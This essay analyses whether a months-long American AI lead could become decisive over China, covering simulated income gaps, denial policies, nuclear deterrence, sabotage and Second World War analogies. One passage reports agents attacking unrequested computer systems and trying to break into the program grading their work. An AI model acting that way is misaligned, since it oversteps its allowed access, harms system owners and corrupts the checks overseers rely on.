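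| Example | Hardware plentiful: βρ against λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.010 against 0.015 | Grows if hardware is plentiful, closes if it is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Grows |

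In the flywheel, β and ρ are both 0.9 and each λ is −0.2, so the technology gap would halve every three and a half years on its own. The link between use and learning is strong enough to overcome that decay. With plentiful hardware, the logarithm of the income ratio would eventually double about once a year. At that rate, a leader with twice its rival's income would have four times as much after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three.

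No economy could grow that fast for long, and in the simulations such leaders usually run short of hardware. When they do, the logarithm doubles every four and a half years, so the same leader would take about 13 years to become 256 times as rich. Sytsma also notes that the gap would eventually stop growing if followers caught up faster the further behind they were.

Whether the "stable gap" shrinks or grows can depend on hardware. The gap takes more than 30 years to halve when hardware is scarce, but it doubles in about five years when hardware is plentiful and the other values are the same.

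In the model, hardware is scarce when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. The United States has perhaps seven times China's computing power, while surveys suggest that Americans use AI only somewhat more than Chinese people. By this definition, the United States has plentiful hardware compared with China, even though its companies want more chips, so the first condition is the relevant one. Whether that condition holds depends mainly on β and ρ, which nobody has measured.

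### What the simulations found

Because the right values are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The range for λz is based partly on how quickly people bought smartphones, and the range for λh on how long it takes to build data centres and chip factories. There was no evidence to narrow the ranges for β and ρ, so both run from 0 to 1.

| Result after 20 years | Share of runs |
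|---|---|
| Gap closing | 21% |
| Gap growing, but income less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| Income at least 100 times the follower's at some point | 51% |

The gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed how often it grew.

To reach an income gap of 100 to one, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its whole national income to match one year of that spending. In the middle row's runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, but these runs also count as decisive economic advantages in the model.

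Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100 to one, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion, meaning a positive λx. Another 80 came from spending income on hardware, and two from deployment alone. These numbers shouldn't be read as probabilities, because Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the runs assumed from the start that a lead in technology reinforces itself. Given the other ranges used, the gap grows in all of those runs.

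About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached a gap of 100 to one, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Somebody who saw only a one-in-five chance that technology would feed itself in this way, but accepted all the other ranges, should expect a gap that large about 20 per cent of the time instead of 51 per cent.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also open to question. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automated research could speed up software progress several times, and chose a fourfold speed-up. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives 0.53. But this number is the speed at which the leader pulls away, while λx multiplies the existing lead. The two match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a larger lead, the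 model uses a bigger speed-up than the estimate supports.

Even with an intelligence explosion, the runs that reached 100 to one took about ten years on average. The model therefore offers little support for the idea that a few months' lead would decide the contest within months. It better supports the view that the follower would have years to react, but that its chances would get worse as it waited.

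### Could the follower stop the leader's growth?

Sytsma tested two policies that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below 100 to one for 20 years.

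| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped. Strong denial worked against an intelligence explosion in about a quarter of runs if the follower began well before the gap reached five to one. Without an explosion, only a few runs reached the 100-to-one gap under strong denial, and they reached it about seven years later.

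Denial did poorly against an explosion partly because the policy Sytsma chose was small by comparison. Strong denial lowers λx by about 0.06, while the explosion runs used values up to 0.50, so most of those values stayed far above zero. A policy that cut off most of the leader's chips would presumably do more.

China, as today's follower, would have trouble carrying out either policy. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, so existing export controls let the leader hold back the follower, whereas Sytsma tested the reverse. China could deny hardware to the United States mainly by using its control of rare earths or by blockading or invading Taiwan, and a move against Taiwan could easily start a war.

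### Nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons does not need to match its rival's AI to deter an attack. Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. As long as China keeps that ability, the United States cannot safely use its AI to conquer or disarm China, and the same is true the other way round.

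An attacker could try to destroy every nuclear weapon in one surprise strike, which would require finding all the submarines and mobile launchers. It could also try to disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do all of this, with better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers and robot factories making thousands of interceptors.

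Nearly complete success would not be enough. China has six submarines that each carry 12 long-range nuclear missiles. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each submarine would still have a 47 per cent chance of missing at least one. In practice the chances are probably not independent, because a sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the others. But the attacker could not test the whole plan in advance, and a single mistake might lead to the destruction of several of its cities.

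For now, the defender also has time to respond. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast, a century of progress would fit into a decade, and submarines built to serve for 40 years might become easy to find long before they retired. A country with a six-month lead would gain about five years of ordinary progress. But it would still have to build the sensors and place them across whole oceans, while its rival moved warheads, built decoys and changed its patrols.

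Deterrence offers little protection against a rival that steals a country's secrets, takes over its export markets or becomes several times as rich, because a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over any of these. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons could also fire them at the first warning of an attack, which would make an accidental war more likely. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that AI which escapes human control could also become entangled with the systems that command nuclear weapons.

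### Sabotage before the lead becomes too large

Rivals could also attack an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, using anything from secret cyber attacks to missile strikes on data centres. If governments expect this, they have little reason to try.

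Data centres make good targets because they are large, use a lot of electricity and are easy to see from space. But sabotage is harder to rely on than nuclear retaliation. A government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, whereas a rival's AI project may look much the same a week before a breakthrough as it did a year earlier, because an intelligence explosion in software would need no new buildings. After an attack, the leader could also restart from stored copies of its models once it had new chips.

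The RAND simulations suggest that early action works best, but early on nobody knows whether a lead will grow or fade. A government that waits to find out may act too late, but if it doesn't wait, it may start a war over a lead that would have disappeared by the next model release.

Bauschard points out that a large American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects. The lead that Amodei and Anthropic want for safety could therefore provoke the attack it is supposed to deter. This danger is greater if China believes the lead would be permanent than if it expects to catch up within a year.

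### Building weapons and answering them

A rival with more factories can quickly erase a lead in weapon design. Suppose one country's AI designs a much better drone, and a rival matches it six months later. The leader makes 10,000 of the new drones a month, so it has 60,000 when the rival starts production. If the rival makes 30,000 a month, it will have as many as the leader after three months and twice as many after a year.

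The leader also faces a hard choice about when to use its advantage. After one month, only the leader has the new drone, but it has just 10,000 of them. If it waits to build more, the rival has more time to study the drone and find a way to counter it. A leader that could also produce drones faster than its rival would not have this problem, because the rival would never catch up in numbers.

Countermeasures do not always require an equally good model. Both sides in Ukraine have kept finding ways around new jamming methods. A country under attack can also disconnect important computers, hide its forces or go back to radios and paper. These measures make a force slower and less effective, but they can keep it fighting until the rival's advantage shrinks.

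In cyber security, the leader's own companies may fix the flaws that its spies want to use. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than they did in all of 2025. People in China who use Firefox get the same fixes. A government that wanted to keep a flaw for attacks would have to leave its own citizens exposed to anyone else who found it.

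### Losing control of the leading AI

A technical lead is useful to a government only if the AI does what the government wants. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the entire internet.

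Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI could escape its makers' control while assuming that China could control it as a weapon. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei does mention that Chinese projects would face the same risk. But the argument about domination still depends on China keeping control of its AI. Sytsma openly presents the RAND results as conditional on AI remaining reliable and under human control.

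The leader can slow down to make its AI safer, but that shrinks its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. If its rival did not wait, a country nine months ahead could wait three or four times before the rival caught up, and a country four months ahead could wait once or twice. A leader that skips the waits keeps more of its lead but runs a greater risk of losing control of its AI.

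### How long an edge must last

Whether a lead of four to nine months matters depends on how quickly the leader can use it. The table's construction times for data centres and chip factories come from Sytsma, and the other times are rough judgements.

| Field | What the leader has to do | Time needed | Is four to nine months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Break in, then copy or disable something | Hours to weeks | Often, for a single operation |
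| Software for weapons already in service | Send out an update and use it before the enemy adapts | Weeks | Yes, but the edge is short |
| Automated AI research | Improve AI faster than the rival can follow | Months, if progress accelerates | Possibly |
| New drones | Design them, prepare factories and build a stock | Months to years | Only against a slower producer |
| Data centres | Build and equip them | 1¼ to 5½ years | Rarely |
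| Chip factories | Build them and start production | 2½ to 6½ years | No |
| Finding nuclear submarines | Invent sensors and place them across oceans | Probably ten years or more | No |
| Use throughout the economy | Reorganise firms and train people | Years to decades | No |

Cyber operations come closest to the case Aschenbrenner describes. An AI system has already broken into a hardened test network in less than a day, and an attacker keeps the secrets it steals even after its rival catches up. The American codebreakers before Midway likewise needed to be ahead for only a few weeks to change the course of the Pacific war. But their warning was useful because the US Navy had aircraft carriers ready to send in response.

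American models have been well ahead of Chinese ones at hacking throughout 2026, but there is no public sign that this has changed the balance of power between the two countries. This evidence is weak, because successful spying would stay secret. Still, it suggests that a lead of several months does not automatically bring domination, even in hacking, where a lead takes effect fastest.

A brief advantage in cyber operations would be more dangerous if the leader used it to make its lead in AI last longer. Suppose a country is six months ahead and can secretly damage its rival's training runs. If each attack delays the rival by three months and the leader can repeat it every three months, the rival never gets any closer. The leader would then have time for the slower fields in the table, such as building weapons and chip factories. The plan would fail if the rival found the intruder, moved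 its research to isolated computers or struck back at the leader's data centres.

Armed forces can also waste a lead by adopting AI slowly. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about one per cent of the US defence budget, and that the real competition is over which military can learn to use it. If an army takes two years to approve, buy and train with a new system, a rival that is nine months behind in AI but needs only one year for those steps will field an equivalent system three months earlier.

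## How are Second World War analogies used in AI policy?

American officials who want the country to build and adopt AI faster often point to the Second World War, when the United States converted its economy to arms production in about two years. They rely mainly on two comparisons. One is a call for a new "Arsenal of Democracy", which puts mass ahead of quality and usually means building large numbers of data centres, power stations and drones. The other is a call for a new "Manhattan Project", which puts quality ahead of mass and means a concentrated effort, often led by the government, to be first with a decisive technology.

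### Two lessons from one war

President Franklin Roosevelt made the phrase "arsenal of democracy" famous in a radio address on 29 December 1940, almost a year before the United States entered the war. He wanted American factories to arm Britain and other countries fighting the Axis. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran in secret from 1942, had the much narrower aim of building an atomic bomb before Germany did.

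| | Arsenal of Democracy | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the war | Too few weapons | A weapon nobody had built |
| Method | Standard designs in many factories | Several risky methods under one command |
| Measure of success | Monthly output | Being first |
| Usual AI version | Data centres, power stations, drones | A dash to build the most capable AI |

The two efforts competed for materials. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, needed a top priority rating from the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials to American factories. Copper was so short that Army engineers borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make magnet coils at Oak Ridge.

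In *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base*, McCoy (2025), a US Army colonel, argues for changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons and uses the Liberty ship as the model of mass production. American yards built 2,710 of these plain cargo ships between 1941 and 1945, and welding and prefabricated parts cut the time to build one from more than 230 days to 42. McCoy contrasts them with the F-35 fighter fleet, which will cost more than $2 trillion over its lifetime and is so expensive to run that the armed forces cut its planned flying hours by 21 per cent.

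McCoy then praises the Manhattan Project for funding several methods at once, and concludes that in such a race "the greatest risk is not failure but delay". The essay recommends long-term orders for weapons that are easy to make, alongside small innovation units with flexible budgets. This division makes sense for weapons, since a country can mass-produce what it already knows how to make and take risks on the rest. It is less helpful for AI models, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

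McCoy leaves out some drawbacks of mass production. Steel in the Liberty ships could turn brittle in cold water, cracks could run right across the welded hulls, and three of the ships broke in two. The essay also credits the rate of shipbuilding with deciding the Battle of the Atlantic, but does not mention the radar and codebreaking that helped defeat the German submarines.

### The arsenal comparison

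Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, calls the Trump administration's military build-up the "arsenal of freedom". AI-powered autonomous weapons are a major part of it, according to The Federalist's *Hegseth* (2025). The Department of War reports that Hegseth began a tour of the same name in January 2026 and visited shipyards, arms companies and other sites in nine states in less than eight weeks. The department also has a policy of "drone dominance". Vergun (2025), in *This Week in DOW*, says officials asked companies whether they could make small drones in massive numbers.

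The comparison suits drones fairly well, because factories have to build each one and armies lose them quickly. It suits data centres less well. Roosevelt's government bought the weapons itself, so manufacturers did not have to find customers. AI companies are building data centres mostly for commercial customers, and their investors will lose money if demand falls short.

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) call the construction of AI data centres one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations in history, and put American companies' spending at about $670 billion in 2026. They think democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead". Their idea of a coalition is closer than most uses of the slogan "arsenal of democracy" to what Roosevelt meant, which was supplying allies. Under the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, the United States sent more than $50 billion of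 aid to over 30 countries.

Benson Pham, who studied politics at San Diego State University, tries to apply the comparison to AI at greater length in *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in Hamiltonian Journal. Pham wants the United States to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Pham thinks the main obstacles are physical and financial, such as waits of up to seven years to connect a data centre to the grid.

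Pham therefore proposes a National AGI Consortium modelled partly on the War Production Board. Companies would hold most of its board seats and match the government's money. The consortium would speed up permits and grid connections, share government computers and pay for safety and testing research that no single company would fund. It could not sell its own AI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

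Pham presents the War Production Board as a partnership in which private firms kept control of their operations, while McCoy stresses its "supreme authority" over industry. Both descriptions are partly right, but Pham leaves out how much the board could forbid. In February 1942 it stopped carmakers from producing civilian cars, which freed their factories and workers for weapons. Pham's consortium would have no such power over AI companies or over the other industries that want the same electricity.

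A carmaker that switched to making tanks in 1942 received drawings of a tank that already worked. Nobody has a proven design for AGI, so building faster would not be enough if the missing step were a scientific idea.

### The Manhattan comparison

The best-known official call for an AI Manhattan Project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

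The commissioners invoked the Manhattan Project, but the specific measures they proposed were more like those of the War Production Board. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", its highest priority, which requires suppliers to fill an order before lower-rated ones. Neither measure would put scientists under a single command in a secret laboratory, as the Manhattan Project did.

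Trump administration officials have used the same comparison. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department has also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*). The department also uses the idea of a race to justify building in quantity. *Powering America's AI Future*, its web page about data centres, states that the leader in AI controls technological, economic and military power, so "AI dominance is essential".

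The largest policy to be compared to the Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale with the Apollo moon programme.

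The Genesis order told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single platform. AI agents would test hypotheses and help run experiments, some in robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and chips, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Genesis is therefore mainly a programme for using AI throughout science, which fits the arguments for wide deployment better than the idea of a race to build one decisive machine.

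The Genesis Mission's funding is also much smaller than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which would be about $125 billion today. The White House asked for about one per cent of that amount, $1.2 billion, for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A draft Senate bill would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis.

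Groves had far fewer such difficulties. Only a few leaders of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project was for, and they helped pass its budget without telling their colleagues. In seven places, Trump's order makes the work depend on money from Congress. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the mission. He also called it "a decade-long endeavor", whereas the Army finished the atomic bomb in about three years.

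Officials who promise to win a new Manhattan Project also tend to leave out how the original race turned out. According to an opinion article on Common Dreams, an American news site, the German threat had largely subsided by the time the project was well under way. Late in 1944, Allied investigators following the armies into Europe found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The project continued anyway, and the United States used its bombs against Japan, which had never been close to building one.

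Other writers draw different lessons from the Manhattan Project. Burnham and Fixler use it to argue for steady investment in talent, while Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) uses it to argue that scientists have considerable influence and are responsible for how they use it. In July 1945, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

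### Chinese comparisons

Chinese leaders more often cite their own nuclear and space programmes than the Allied war effort. Their usual example is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo to advance AI through the "whole-nation system", which concentrates state resources on a few priorities.

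The Chinese programme resembles the Manhattan Project in its methods, but China was catching up with countries that already had these technologies. Like the first Soviet satellite, the programme shows that a state can reach a narrow technical goal while most of its industry remains backward.

Chinese commentators on the trade dispute with the United States have also gone back to *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures from 1938 in which Mao Zedong argued that China could wear down a stronger Japan in a long war. Applied to AI, this argument favors patience and self-reliance over a race to be first. People who use it this way often leave out that American forces did the most to defeat Japan.

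Chinese state media also use the language of economic warfare. After DeepSeek released R1, the news agency Xinhua described Chinese companies as breaking through a "technology blockade".

### Critics of the analogies

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist, accepts part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She thinks that too much depends on one person in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

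But nuclear weapons and AI models cause harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon does damage when its owner fires it, while an AI model may do damage months after its release, when a customer uses it to plan a cyber attack or develop a biological weapon. Gibbons cites two other experts who argue that nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a powerful technology for anyone to use and improve. A government that focuses mainly on getting the technology first may therefore neglect what happens once millions of people have it. Gibbons wants to give the US government more time to deal with these dangers.

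The economic historian Adam Tooze objects that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project hides the role of private profit. *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that the government could have cancelled the Manhattan Project in 1942 without causing a stock-market crash, whereas halting AI investment might well cause one. Investors therefore have a strong interest in continuing even if the risks grow. In a column that the Chinese outlet Caixin also published, Tooze adds that the White House's comparison creates urgency but also reassures people, who know that the Manhattan Project succeeded and that America won the war.

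*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) criticises the idea of a race. It compares how officials and internet users in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the American export controls of the time allowed. American officials took this as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, took it as evidence that they had failed. Reddit users talked more about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu noted that R1 still depended on Nvidia's software.

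Liu and Widder describe a loop in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting data centres and controls as proof that the race is real. R1's modest need for compute could have been a reason to build less, but American officials called for faster construction.

The study is good evidence that officials can turn almost any result into an argument for more spending. It does not show that the rivalry is imaginary. Researchers can measure the gap between the two countries' models, and governments can exaggerate a real contest. A simple test of anyone who says the country is in a race is to ask what result would persuade them to spend less.

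### Why an imperfect analogy can still be useful

A comparison does not need to be accurate in every respect to help a government act. In December 1940 Roosevelt defended the plan to supply Britain by comparing it to lending a garden hose to a neighbour whose house was on fire. Senator Robert Taft replied that lending weapons was more like lending chewing gum, because nobody would want them back. Taft was right, but his objection concerned only whether the weapons would be returned. The comparison was still accurate about the main reason for the policy, which was that the war could spread to the United States as a fire can spread to the house next door.

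Tooze accepts that a consoling story can rally allies to a fight they might win, but thinks it can also lead people to underestimate how new the situation is. Genesis gives some support to both points. According to Wilkinson, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Its consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 in November. Nobody knows how much of this is due to the Manhattan label, and the label did not persuade Congress to approve the budget request.

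Historical comparisons can also help explain behaviour. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people continue to develop AI that they think could destroy civilisation, and finds similar arguments among the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligent AI is possible, somebody will very probably build it. This analogy depends only on people having similar motives, so the many technical differences between bombs and AI matter less.

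### How analogies mislead decision-makers

In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed how easily irrelevant details can bring an analogy to mind. He asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. One version contained hints of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in railway boxcars, and another contained hints of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. The hints had no bearing on the right policy, but students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention.

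In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied the real decisions behind the American escalation in Vietnam in 1965. Many of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion. The comparison gave them reason to think that intervention could work, but also reason not to invade the North, because China had sent its army into Korea when American troops approached its border. Khong argues that the comparison helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops in the South rather than withdrawal or a larger war.

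George Ball, a senior official, instead compared the situation to France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but failed to persuade the others. Khong found that policymakers tend to choose analogies based on surface similarities and keep using them even when the evidence contradicts them.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May (1986) suggest a remedy in *Thinking in Time*. Before debating what to do, officials should separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, then list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a new virus killed a soldier in New Jersey. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness.

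### Testing the case for an AGI Manhattan Project

The table applies Neustadt and May's method to the commission's proposal of 2024.

| | Manhattan Project | AGI programme | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness: a feared rival | Germany might build a bomb first | China might reach AGI first | Keep checking how close the rival is |
| Likeness: uncertain methods | Several ways to make material for a bomb | Several ways to improve AI | Pay for more than one |
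| Likeness: industrial needs | Huge plants and scarce metals | Chips, data centres and electricity | Secure supplies early |
| Difference: private effort | No company was building a bomb | Several companies are trying to build AGI | Ask what public money would add |
| Difference: finishing line | A test explosion in July 1945 | No agreed test | Define success before starting |
| Difference: secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of Congress | Announced in a public report | Expect the rival to respond |
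| Difference: copying | Each bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium | A stolen model can run on the thief's chips | Protect the weights from the start |

The similarities to the Manhattan Project support buying supplies early and trying several methods, which a government could do without a crash programme. The differences mostly weaken the case for one. For example, if nobody can agree on what counts as AGI, officials can always claim that the country is about to reach it or about to lose the race. A public announcement also gives China a reason to speed up its own work, whereas the Manhattan Project's leaders tried to keep Germany from learning that there was a race.

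Money is also less of an obstacle for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that companies are spending $670 billion, some of it abroad. As a share of the economy, that is more than five times what the Manhattan Project spent at its peak. A government programme of the same relative size as the Manhattan Project would therefore add less than a fifth to this spending.

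The commission's DX rating would address a real shortage, but it can only change who gets chips first. The War Production Board controlled copper and steel that came largely from American mines and mills, and it could order factories to stop using them for civilian goods. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where an American priority rating has no legal force. Washington could send more of Nvidia's chips to a national project by making other American customers wait, but total supply would not grow until somebody built more factories.
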